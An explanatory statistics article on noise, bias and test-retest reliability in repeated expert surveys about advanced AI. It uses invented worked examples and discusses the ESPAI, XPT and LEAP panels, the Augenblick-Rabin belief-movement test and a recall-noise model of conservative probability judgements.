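# Noise and bias in repeated expert probability judgements about advanced AI

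## Noise, bias and the surveys that ask experts about AI

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking knowledgeable people to estimate things that nobody can yet measure, such as the chance that a dam fails or the year a technology arrives. Researchers use it heavily for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because there are few past cases to count. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009, and some organisations now survey experts every year or even every month. Experts give different answers to the same question, and one expert may give different answers when asked twice. This variation is called noise. The answers may also be biased, meaning that they tend to be too high or too low as a group. Averaging many answers reduces the noise but not the bias, so the amount of each matters to anyone who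 relies on a survey's headline figure.

### Four experts, two answers each

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

Imagine four experts who answer that question in spring and again in autumn, with no relevant news in between. The figures here are invented.

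| Expert | Spring | Autumn | Own average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| D | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Group | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All four changed their answer by ten points, and the group average did not move at all.

Suppose the right answer, meaning the one someone would give if they made the best possible use of today's evidence, is 50%. The group average is 60%, so the bias is +10 points. The variance measures the noise. It is the average squared distance between each answer and the group average, which here is 150 squared percentage points. The mean squared error measures the total error. It is the average squared distance between each answer and the right answer, which here is 250. This equals the squared bias (100) plus the variance (150).

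The sum works out for any set of answers. Write x for a single answer, m for the average of all of them and t for the right answer. Then x − t = (x − m) + (m − t). Squaring the right-hand side produces two squares and a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − t). Averaged over all the answers the cross term is zero, because distances from an average always cancel out. What remains is

mean squared error = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)² = bias² + variance.

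Squaring the errors gives large ones disproportionate weight. D's spring answer of 80% contributes 900 of the 2,000 squared points in the total for the eight answers. Squaring also counts bias and noise equally, so a group with a bias of ten points and no scatter has the same average squared error as a group with no bias and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of ten points.

The noise itself has parts. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Noise* (2021) brought the subject to a wide readership, distinguish level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's answers when nothing relevant has changed. In the table each answer sits five points from its author's own average, which contributes 25 to the variance of 150. The other 125 comes from the differences between the four personal averages. (This treats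 the eight answers as all there are. To estimate an expert's occasion noise in general from only two answers, a statistician would double the 25, since two answers lie closer to their own average than to the expert's long-run one.)

Separating level noise from pattern noise requires a second question. Suppose the group averages 30% on it, while D averages 35% and C averages 25%. D was 15 points above the group on the first question and is 5 above on the second, so D tends to answer about 10 points high. Such differences between people are level noise. D's remaining deviations, +5 on the first question and −5 on the second, are pattern noise, which is a person's particular response to particular questions. C is 5 points above the group on the first question and 5 below on the second, so C contributes pattern noise but no level noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count occasion noise as a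 component of pattern noise, because a passing mood and a settled quirk look identical on a single day. A survey that repeats its questions may be able to distinguish them.

It is hard to measure noise cleanly by asking an expert the same question five times in a day, because the expert will remember the earlier answers and repeat them. AI models have no such memory between runs. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking models a question five times in one day, with the wording taken directly from a survey of AI researchers. In 72% of the combinations of model and setting analysed, the model named the same primary cause of catastrophe in all five runs. The prompts were not identical, because the researchers shuffled the list of causes for every call.

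### What shows without an outcome

Noise can be measured long before anyone knows what happens in 2050. The variance of 150 was calculated from the answers and their average, without the right answer, t. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the spread of the holes is visible but the bull's-eye is not. The same four answers would have no bias and a mean squared error of 150 if the right answer were 60%, but a bias of −30 and a mean squared error of 1,050 if it were 90%.

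The mean squared error of the experts' judgements is at least as large as their variance, whatever the truth turns out to be, because squared bias cannot be negative. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers similarly argues that, because predictions differ so widely, individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though this leaves open whether the group's combined judgement is any good.

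The outcome of a single event is of limited help in judging a forecast, because we observe only whether the event happened, not how probable it was. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the harmful event occurs, the eight answers in the table have an average Brier score of 0.175. A forecaster who said 50%, the right answer by assumption, scores 0.25. The biased group scores better in this case because its answers leaned toward the outcome that occurred. If the event does not occur, the group does worse than that forecaster, with an average of 0.375. The two cases are equally likely by assumption, so the group's expected score is 0.275. This is the unavoidable 0.25 plus 0.025, which is the mean squared error of 250 converted from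 percentage points to decimals.

It takes many questions to expose a bias. The test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% occur. Calibration is only one part of accuracy. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but nearly useless. For advanced AI, even this limited test is mostly impossible for now, because the questions people care about most concern 2040, 2050 or 2100. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main gaps.

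Percentage points can also be a poor measure of difference near the ends of the scale. A one-point rise doubles a risk of 1% but is trivial for most purposes at 50%. Odds, calculated as p/(1 − p), show these differences more clearly. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, 80% is odds of 4 and 99% is odds of 99. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, has no end points. It is 0 at 50%, about +4.6 at 99% and about −4.6 at 1%. The choice of scale matters for AI because many of the probabilities experts give for catastrophe are small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster (a person selected for accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) gave 1%. These figures are five points apart, but the experts' odds are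 more than six times the superforecasters'.

### Uncertainty and disagreement are something else

An expert may say that generative AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, but that anything from 9% to 28% would not surprise her. The width of that range shows how uncertain she is. If a colleague's best guess is 30%, they disagree. Noise is different from both uncertainty and disagreement, and a survey can report much about those two without measuring noise.

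The clearest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the panel behind the question about harm. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first three surveys. On many questions, LEAP's experts give a median, a 25th percentile and a 75th percentile. The researchers fit a probability curve to each person's numbers and combine the curves into one pooled distribution. They then use the law of total variance to split the pooled variance into the average of the individual variances, which measures uncertainty within forecasters, and the variance of the individual means, which measures disagreement between them.

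For work hours in 2030, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 points, or a variance of about 484. Uncertainty within forecasters accounts for 53% of that variance and disagreement between them for 47%. Across all the questions where forecasters could express a range, uncertainty accounted for 49% and disagreement for 51%. The exact shares depend on the curves, since three numbers near the middle of a distribution give little information about its tails. They also depend on the form of the question. For a yes-or-no event, a stated 60% already includes the expert's uncertainty about the outcome. When the same law is applied to the eight answers in the table, uncertainty within forecasters accounts for about 94% of the variance.

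The 49% describes how wide a range people state. It doesn't measure humility, and the 51% doesn't measure noise. One expert could give the same very wide range every time, while another gives a narrow range that changes from month to month.

The 51% is closer to noise, but it has several sources. Some of it is level and pattern noise, and some is occasion noise, which cannot be separated from the rest when experts answer only once. In the invented case, the variance among the four experts was 200 in spring and 100 in autumn, though their underlying views had not changed. Some of the variation may be useful, because experts know different things. An economist and a chip designer who disagree about electricity use may each know part of the answer. Other experts may have read the question differently, which Murphy and colleagues try to limit with detailed rules for deciding what counts. Sarma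 and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AI timelines to differing definitions, but they find that a substantial part remains when definitions and information are the same. People with similar training in the same organisation still draw very different conclusions from the same data. This remaining disagreement looks a lot like level and pattern noise, though nobody has measured it.

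Bias is in neither share. If every panellist moved every answer up by ten points, both percentages would stay exactly where they are.

### Three surveys and two ways of repeating

Much of the evidence on expert opinion about AI comes from three projects, and they repeat their questions in different ways.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the largest survey that asks experts about AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. The group writes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, using two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the survey went to 18,459 working email addresses and offered a payment of $50, and that 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. To keep the survey short, each respondent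 sees a random selection of the questions. The survey's best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities. Half receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and supply the years, and half receive fixed years and supply the probabilities, a difference in wording that shifts the answers. Grace and colleagues then fit a curve to each person's three pairs and average the curves.

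In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. These still appear to be the latest published figures. AI Impacts described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one in early 2026.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was smaller and far more intensive. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear and biological risks. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 169 forecasters, who went through four stages of deliberation and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive written arguments. Forecasters could revise their own answers during the tournament, but they did so after reading and arguing with one another, so a changed answer might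 reflect persuasion as easily as noise. The institute found that few forecasters changed their minds.

LEAP, from the same institute, began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. Each month its members receive five or six forecasting questions and write out their reasons. The first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. Depending on the question, respondents give the probability of an event, a range or a single best estimate.

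In a few LEAP questions, panellists forecast what the panel itself will say in a later year. One of these questions covered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the forecasts of the panel's future opinion as if they were probabilities of the scenarios, and the institute revised the wording, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

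All these projects also consider "bias" in a narrower sense, the kind that comes from who chooses to reply. In LEAP's first survey, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the headline results barely changed. AI Impacts points out that the median probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5% both in the full sample and among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. Both checks give some reassurance that the sample resembles the wider group of experts, but they don't test whether that group's estimates are systematically too high or too low, which is what bias means in the error equation.

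For studying noise, the most important feature of a repeated survey is who answers the second time. ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each round asks a new sample nearly the same questions. This design can track a field's average opinion. The thirteen-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is too large to attribute to sampling chance, and Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four added venues held similar opinions to the rest. But the design cannot show how many individuals changed their minds, or in which direction. If the four invented experts had been two large random samples, the report would have shown 60% in both rounds.

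Repeated cross-sections can show a change in the average forecast, but a panel, which surveys the same people each time, also shows how individuals changed their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. They know of only one earlier repeated sample, in which researchers matched later answers to people who had taken the 2016 survey. LEAP first repeated a question in April and May 2026, nine months after its first survey. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society, on which credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the level experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose on average from 7.86 to 8.06. Among the 264 experts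 and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level.

One weakness of panels is that people leave. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first and the second, and one commenter on the XPT announcement cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Only those who stay give a second answer, and they may be steadier or more interested in the subject than those who leave. New AI systems also came out in the nine months between LEAP's two rounds, so a panellist who changed a forecast may have been responding sensibly to news.

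## How much an expert's answer changes when the question is asked again

The obvious way to measure occasion noise is to ask people the same question twice, some time apart. Test-retest reliability is how closely the two sets of answers match. There seems to be no such study on advanced AI with a gap short enough to rule out relevant news. The evidence must therefore come from other professions and other questions, and from AI panels whose members had months or years to learn something between answers.

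### Retests in other fields

Ashton (2000) reviewed research on professionals who judged the same case twice, in tasks that resembled their everyday work. The studies covered medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Some researchers included repeat cases in a single session, and others repeated the whole task a few days to several months later. Average reliability differed between the areas and between these two designs. The studies varied so much in approach and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

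None of the figures in his review applies directly to AI experts. Meteorologists are the closest match in one respect, because they state probabilities for a living, but they find out the next day whether it rained, whereas someone who puts a probability on an event in 2050 gets no such correction.

Students who guess their future earnings are in a more similar position, because they also estimate something years away without feedback. Diaz-Serrano and Nilsson (2017), in *The Reliability of Students' Earnings Expectations*, retested such guesses and found a reliability of about 0.59 in 2015 and 0.67 in 2016, using the logarithm of expected earnings. In the usual model each answer is a stable view plus a random error, and reliability is the share of the variance among answers that comes from stable differences between people:

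reliability = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance).

On that reading, about 41% of the variance in the students' answers in 2015 was noise, and about 33% in 2016.

Reliability figures can mislead because they depend on how much panel members differ from one another, as well as on how steady each member is. Suppose every member of a panel has an occasion noise variance of 50 squared percentage points, or a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the members' stable views differ widely, with a variance of 450, the reliability is 0.9. If they mostly agree, with a variance of 50, it is 0.5, even though each member is just as steady. Diaz-Serrano and Nilsson warn that homogeneous samples exaggerate the problem of measurement error, and they show how to adjust a reliability figure for a more or less varied group.

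The students' figures can still give a rough idea of how large occasion noise might be among LEAP's forecasters. Their forecasts of AI-assisted work hours in 2030 had a variance of about 227 squared points. If 41% of that variance were occasion noise, as it was for the students, the noise would have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. This is a guess, and LEAP's experts may be much steadier than the students, since they spend longer on their answers and know the subject.

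People's accuracy can also vary between surveys, which is a different measure from how much their answers change. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues followed 1,147 people recruited online through a series of forecasting surveys (*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a 2024 conference poster). When people spread probabilities over fixed ranges, their accuracy in the first survey had a correlation of only 0.26 with their accuracy in the fifth. When they instead named the values that matched fixed probabilities, the correlation was 0.58. The researchers swapped the formats between the two surveys, so each person's two scores in a given format came from different questions. The correlation of 0.26 therefore reflects inconsistent judgement, luck in how events turned out and differences between the questions. On one set of six questions, scores in the probability format had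 almost no internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.06 in the first survey, where 1 would be perfect). Forecasters selected for their scores on a handful of probability questions probably owe much of their success to luck.

### A high correlation can hide a large change

Researchers often report test-retest reliability as a correlation between the two sets of answers. In the invented example of four experts, the answers were 40, 60, 60 and 80% in spring and 50, 50, 70 and 70% in autumn, which gives a correlation of 0.71. The correlation would still be 0.71 if every autumn answer were 20 points higher, raising the group average from 60% to 80%, or if every autumn answer were halved, lowering the average to 30%. It would be perfect if every expert doubled their estimate of a catastrophe, because a correlation depends only on whether the people who answer relatively high the first time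 also do so the second time.

Regression can make experts with extreme answers appear to have become more moderate when the change is due to chance. The line that best predicts the autumn answers from the spring ones has a slope of 0.5, so for every ten points an expert was above the average in spring, it places her five points above the average in autumn. The line that predicts spring answers from autumn ones has a slope of 1, so it shows no moderation. The slopes differ because the most extreme spring answers were extreme partly by chance, and the same chance effects did not recur in autumn.

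Curley and Golden (1996), in *Improved test-retest reliability criteria as applied to probability assessments*, argue against using regression coefficients to detect systematic response error. They instead test directly for shifts in the level of answers (mean or median) and in their spread (variance). In their data on probability judgements, shifts in level were about 2.5 times as likely as shifts in spread. The shifts in level favoured no direction, so a group average could have hidden them as easily as a correlation could. The spread of answers tended to shrink during the early sessions, so when a panel uses its first survey as the baseline, some of what looks like a change of opinion may be people getting used to the task.

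The noise can be estimated most directly from the changes in the experts' answers. All four experts moved by ten points, so the average squared change is 100. Each change includes the random error in both the old and the new answer, so the estimated noise variance of a single answer is half of that, or 50, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 points. Halving works only if the two errors are independent and nothing else has changed.

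### Memory and news

If an expert remembers her earlier answer, her second answer is not independent of it. Suppose she settles halfway between the earlier answer and the one she would give afresh. Her answer then changes half as much as it should, so a noise of 7 points is measured as 3.5. If she simply repeats the earlier answer, her noise appears to be zero. The same dependence limits what a person can gain by averaging two of her own answers. LEAP collects written reasons, which may make it easier for experts to reconstruct their earlier answers.

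Asking again after a short gap tends to understate the noise, because experts may remember their first answers. A longer gap solves that problem but tends to overstate the noise, unless there is some way to subtract what the experts have learned in the meantime. A radiologist who looks again at a year-old X-ray sees the same film, but an expert who forecasts AI twice in one year has new evidence the second time, and a good forecaster should have changed some answers.

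### How much a rational forecaster should move

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a way to check changing forecasts without knowing what the news was or how informative it was. It uses a property of Bayesian forecasters, who revise their probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require. A Bayesian's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If she expected her probability to be higher tomorrow, she should already have raised it today. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

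Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If p₀ is her first answer and p_T her last, after T changes, her uncertainty reduction is p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T). For a Bayesian the two are equal on average:

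expected movement = expected value of p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T).

Their example is a person who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both will land heads. She starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it lands heads, she rises to 50%, and the second toss takes her to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16. Her initial uncertainty was 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and her final uncertainty is zero.

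The proof takes a few lines. For a single change from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The first factor is fixed once p is known. The second averages to zero because p is the average of all the values that q might take. The product therefore averages to zero, and so does the sum over any number of changes. Movement exceeds uncertainty reduction when forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%. A forecaster who starts at exactly 50% always passes the test on her first change, however unreasonable it is, because 2p − 1 is zero.

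Suppose an expert answers 20%, 35%, 20% and 30% in four successive surveys. Her movement is 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.055. Her uncertainty rises from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the uncertainty reduction is −0.05. The excess of movement over uncertainty reduction is therefore 0.055 + 0.05 = 0.105. For a Bayesian, this excess would average zero.

Her series is far too short to show that she is noisy. The equality holds for the average over all the histories that might have happened, and she lived through only one. A Bayesian who starts at 20% will on average accumulate a movement of 0.16 by the time the question is settled, and this expert has accumulated about a third of that so far. Augenblick and Rabin also derive limits on how often a single Bayesian series can move a lot. For a start at 20%, total movement can exceed about 2.2 no more than 5% of the time, and she would need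 nearly a hundred swings of 15 points to reach that level.

A rational forecast can move back and forth without becoming more certain. Augenblick and Rabin describe two politicians who take turns to appear in public, each with a one-in-four chance per appearance of a gaffe that loses the election. Until one of them makes a gaffe, an observer's probability that a given politician will win alternates between 3/7 and 4/7, because whoever appeared last is ahead until the other appears. After three appearances without a gaffe, which happens 42% of the time, the observer has changed the forecast three times and is no more certain than at the start.

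We can conclude even less from an answer that never changes than from one that does, because the forecaster may be ignoring the news or there may have been no news that justified a change.

The test becomes useful with many series. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use their standard version only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 55 experts like the one above. In their simulations of forecasters who moderately overreact to evidence, the test detected the error 62% of the time with a hundred series but only 10% of the time with ten, not far above the false alarm rate of about 5%.

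### What noise adds to movement

Suppose an expert's beliefs are Bayesian but she reports each one with a random error. The errors average zero, have variance σ² and are independent of one another and of her beliefs. The change from one report to the next is then the change in her belief, plus the new error, minus the old one. Each of the two errors adds σ² on average to the square of this change, and the cross terms average zero. The errors therefore add 2σ² of movement per change on average, or 2Tσ² over T changes.

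The error barely changes her measured uncertainty reduction. It lowers the average value of p(1 − p) by σ² for both the first and last answers, so the two effects cancel. The full 2Tσ² therefore appears as excess movement.

With a noise of 7 points, σ² is about 0.005, so noise adds about 0.03 of movement over three changes. That is more than half of the 0.055 for the expert who gave four answers. If her real belief had never changed, a noise of slightly under 10 points would produce all of that movement on average.

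The model works less well near 0% and 100%. An expert who believes the probability is 1% can't answer 7 points too low, because the lowest possible answer is 0%. Her errors must either be smaller or tend upwards, in which case they no longer average zero.

The effect of noise depends on how much there was to learn. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who starts at 50% and receives twenty signals, each correct three times out of four. When they added enough error that reports of a 50% belief mostly fell between 40% and 60%, movement rose by only 8.4%. Rounding to the nearest 5% had almost no effect in the main simulation, and rounding to the nearest 10% added about 9%.

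But their simulated forecaster moves most of the way to certainty, and her errors shrink as she does. Neither happens when an expert forecasts what AI will be like in 2050. If nine months of news justify a change of 5 percentage points in her forecast, the movement due to learning, measured as the squared change, is 0.0025. Noise of 7 points in each of the two answers adds about 0.01 on average, four times as much. When experts answer long-range questions every few months, even modest noise can outweigh the effect of what they have learned.

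### Noise or overreaction

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers encouraged them to update often and paid them for taking part, regardless of accuracy. The data contain 593,218 probabilities, including the final outcomes, which the researchers added where forecasters had not recorded them. The average excess movement was 0.0137 per change, against an average uncertainty reduction of 0.0683, which means the forecasters moved 20% too much.

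Response error could explain that if its standard deviation averaged about 8 points, the value at which 2σ² equals 0.0137. Since errors must be small near 0% and 100%, they would have to be larger in the middle, with a standard deviation of about 13 points for a belief of 50%. Someone who believed 50% would then report anything from about 25% to 75%. Augenblick and Rabin find this implausibly high for measurement error, but retesting the same forecasters within a few days, with little news in between, would be a better guide than a judgement of plausibility.

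Forecasters whose probabilities moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to show excess movement in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among forecasters who made an above-average number of forecasts, so excess movement is partly a personal trait. It may come from a habit of overreacting, but some people may also just be consistently noisier than others.

Overreaction to news also produces excess movement. The expert who moved from 20% to 35% and then back to 20% may have seen an impressive demonstration that justified a rise to only 25%, overreacted, and then come back down after later evidence. Or perhaps nothing relevant happened and she was anxious on the day of the second survey. Her answers are the same in both cases, so the excess movement is too. Neglecting earlier knowledge has a similar effect, while underreacting to news reduces movement. A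 panel of noisy experts who underreact could therefore pass the test because the two faults offset each other.

Augenblick and Rabin add that random swings in a belief a person really holds might count as a failure of rationality rather than an error to remove. The difference between noise and overreaction matters to someone who uses the forecasts because, when experts overreact to the same headline, averaging their answers does not remove the overreaction.

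The order of the changes helps somewhat in estimating the noise. An answer that is too high by accident makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of AI models' beliefs, uses this pattern and points out that two consecutive changes share exactly one error, with opposite signs. If the underlying beliefs are Bayesian, the product of two consecutive changes therefore averages −σ², minus the variance of the noise. In the series 20%, 35%, 20%, 30%, the two products are −0.0225 and −0.015. Their average implies noise of about 14 points, but two products are too few for a reliable estimate.

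With hundreds of series, the method could separate noise from a tendency to give every piece of evidence too much weight. Augenblick and Rabin note that this tendency leaves little direct correlation between one change and the next. But the method can't separate noise from overreaction that a person corrects the following month, because both produce the same zigzag. It also needs at least three answers from each person, which neither of the AI panels below provides.

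### Forty-nine researchers, three years apart

The earliest repeated sample of AI experts dates from 2019. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey of AI researchers. They received 84 replies, and after exclusions they could match 49 people who had answered the same version of the question both times. Using the same version matters because people give much earlier dates when the question fixes the probabilities than when it fixes the years. The 49 people gave their second answers a little over three years after their first.

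As a group, these 49 researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062 when asked in 2016, and by 2076 when asked in 2019. Zhang and colleagues found that this 14-year shift was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose each researcher's date carried a random error with a standard deviation of 35 years, which is large but not absurd for a question whose answers span generations. Each person's change would contain two such errors, for a standard deviation of about 49 years, and the average of 49 changes would have a standard error of 7 years. A shift of 14 years would then lie right at the usual threshold of significance even if nobody had learned anything. (Zhang and colleagues combined the answers by taking medians of fitted curves, so this is only a guide to the scale.)

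Their fresh sample of 2019 makes the shift harder to interpret. Those respondents gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for everyone in the 2016 survey. But the 2019 question set an easier target, machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The 2016 question required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The similar dates could therefore conceal a move towards later ones. Forecasts for nearer milestones, however, moved earlier. In the 2019 survey, the date for a 50% chance of an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. If news about AI led the 49 researchers to give a later date for HLMI, it did not make respondents pessimistic about progress in general.

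Respondents may also differ from non-respondents. Of the respondents, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of non-respondents, and in the fresh sample researchers with Asian degrees expected human-level machines much sooner than those with North American degrees. This difference cannot by itself shift the answers of the same 49 people, but it makes their dates a poor guide to what all 352 would have said.

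The movement test doesn't help with a date alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for quantities such as a year or a price, any amount of back-and-forth movement is consistent with Bayesian updating unless one also knows how uncertain the forecaster was. The expected movement of her estimate must equal the expected fall in its variance, and for a distant date most of that variance comes from a tail that three answers barely pin down. We also can't tell from the dates 2062 and 2076 how far individuals moved. Every researcher might have added 14 years, or some might have added 60 while others gave earlier dates than before.

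### One question, nine months apart

LEAP's repeat of its Technological Richter Scale question is larger and includes more information about individuals. Both times, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to divide probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040. The repeat wave also asked how long a software task AI will be able to complete, but that question had no earlier round for comparison.

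| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 returning experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. But one level is a big step on this scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Someone could go from expecting AI to matter as much as credit cards to expecting it to matter almost as much as electricity and still count among the 74%.

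The average shift explains little of the individual movement. If every panellist had risen by 0.2 or 0.4 of a level, nobody would have moved by more than one level, yet 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. If the changes followed a bell curve, those shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 of a level, though the fit is crude because a curve with exactly those shares would have an average shift of only 0.08. If none of that scatter came from learning, each answer would have an occasion noise of 0.9/√2, or about 0.6 of a level. The real figure is probably lower, because some people who moved had surely learned something the others had not.

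Individual noise is less likely to explain the upward shift in the averages. With a scatter of 0.9 and 264 people, chance would move the combined average by only about 0.06. Regression towards the mean does not explain the shift either, because the institute defined the groups by expertise and track record, not by their 2025 answers. The public's answers barely changed over the same nine months, which fits the idea that experts and superforecasters responded to developments that most people do not follow closely.

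The response may still have been the wrong size. New models and a wave of excitement reach the whole panel at once, and a shared mood in one spring would raise every average because the individual errors would not cancel out. Superforecasters also moved about twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. They may have caught up with the evidence or drifted towards the experts' opinion. Some of the individual scatter may also come from the 2025 answers, which were from the panel's first survey. Curley and Golden's subjects gave more variable answers in their early sessions.

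The institute also reports which level each person thought most likely, and the change looks larger by this measure. The share of matched experts who favoured "technology of the century", the level of electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 (38%) and "technology of the century" in 2026 (43%). However, a person's most likely level can change after a very small shift in probability. An expert who gives 34% to level 7 and 33% to level 8 needs to move only one point to level 8 to favour it instead. The full probabilities are therefore more informative about both noise and learning.

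Those probabilities would allow a version of the movement test, since Augenblick and Rabin show how to add up movement and uncertainty reduction over all the levels. But with only one question, the 264 people would not provide independent tests. Suppose that a real breakthrough justified raising the chance of some level from 20% to 35%, and that every panellist rightly did so. Each would show an excess movement of 0.09 on that level, and so would the panel average. The panel would appear to overreact because of one surprising year. Augenblick and Rabin averaged over 291 events, and still allowed for forecasters' responses to the same event being related.

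The institute could largely separate occasion noise from real changes of view by asking a random part of the panel the question again after two quiet weeks. If the changes over two weeks had a standard deviation of 0.6 of a level, their variance would be 0.36, compared with 0.81 over nine months. Occasion noise would then account for about 44% of the nine-month variance, and the remaining 56% would reflect real changes of view, whether or not they were justified. Some panellists would remember their first answers, so the 44% would be more likely too low than too high.

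## How random errors of recall become a systematic bias

A random error can raise an answer near 0% by more than it can lower it, and many of the probabilities people most want from AI experts are near 0%. In one model from psychology, purely random mistakes shift answers towards 50%, and averaging more answers does not remove this bias.

### Misread memories

The probability theory plus noise model, which Costello and Watts (2014) present in *Surprisingly Rational*, assumes that people judge how likely an event is by counting cases in memory. Suppose someone remembers m cases, each marked 1 if the event happened in that case and 0 if it did not. If T of the marks are 1, the remembered frequency is P = T/m, and a person with perfect recall would answer P. A real person misreads each mark with a small probability d, the recall error rate. She is as likely to misread a given 1 as a given 0,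 and she makes fresh mistakes each time she consults her memory.

On average she correctly reads T(1 − d) of the 1s and mistakes (m − T)d of the 0s for 1s. Dividing the total by m gives

expected answer = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

The bias is the expected answer minus P, or d(1 − 2P). It is zero when P is 50%, positive when P is lower and negative when P is higher, and largest at the ends of the scale. This is a regressive bias, which psychologists also call conservatism.

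Each 0 is as likely to be misread as each 1, but when an event is rare there are many more 0s to misread, so the errors push the estimate upward. Suppose an expert remembers 1,000 cases, only one of which is a 1, and misreads each case with probability d = 0.05. She will misread about 50 of the 999 0s as 1s and will probably read the single 1 correctly. She therefore counts about 51 cases and answers 5.1%, when the remembered frequency is 0.1%.

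| Remembered frequency | Expected answer (d = 0.05) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 23.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 99% | 94.1% |

A tenfold difference between two small risks almost disappears, since 0.1% and 1% become 5.1% and 5.9%. The odds of the 0.1% risk rise more than fiftyfold, while those of the 20% risk rise by about a fifth.
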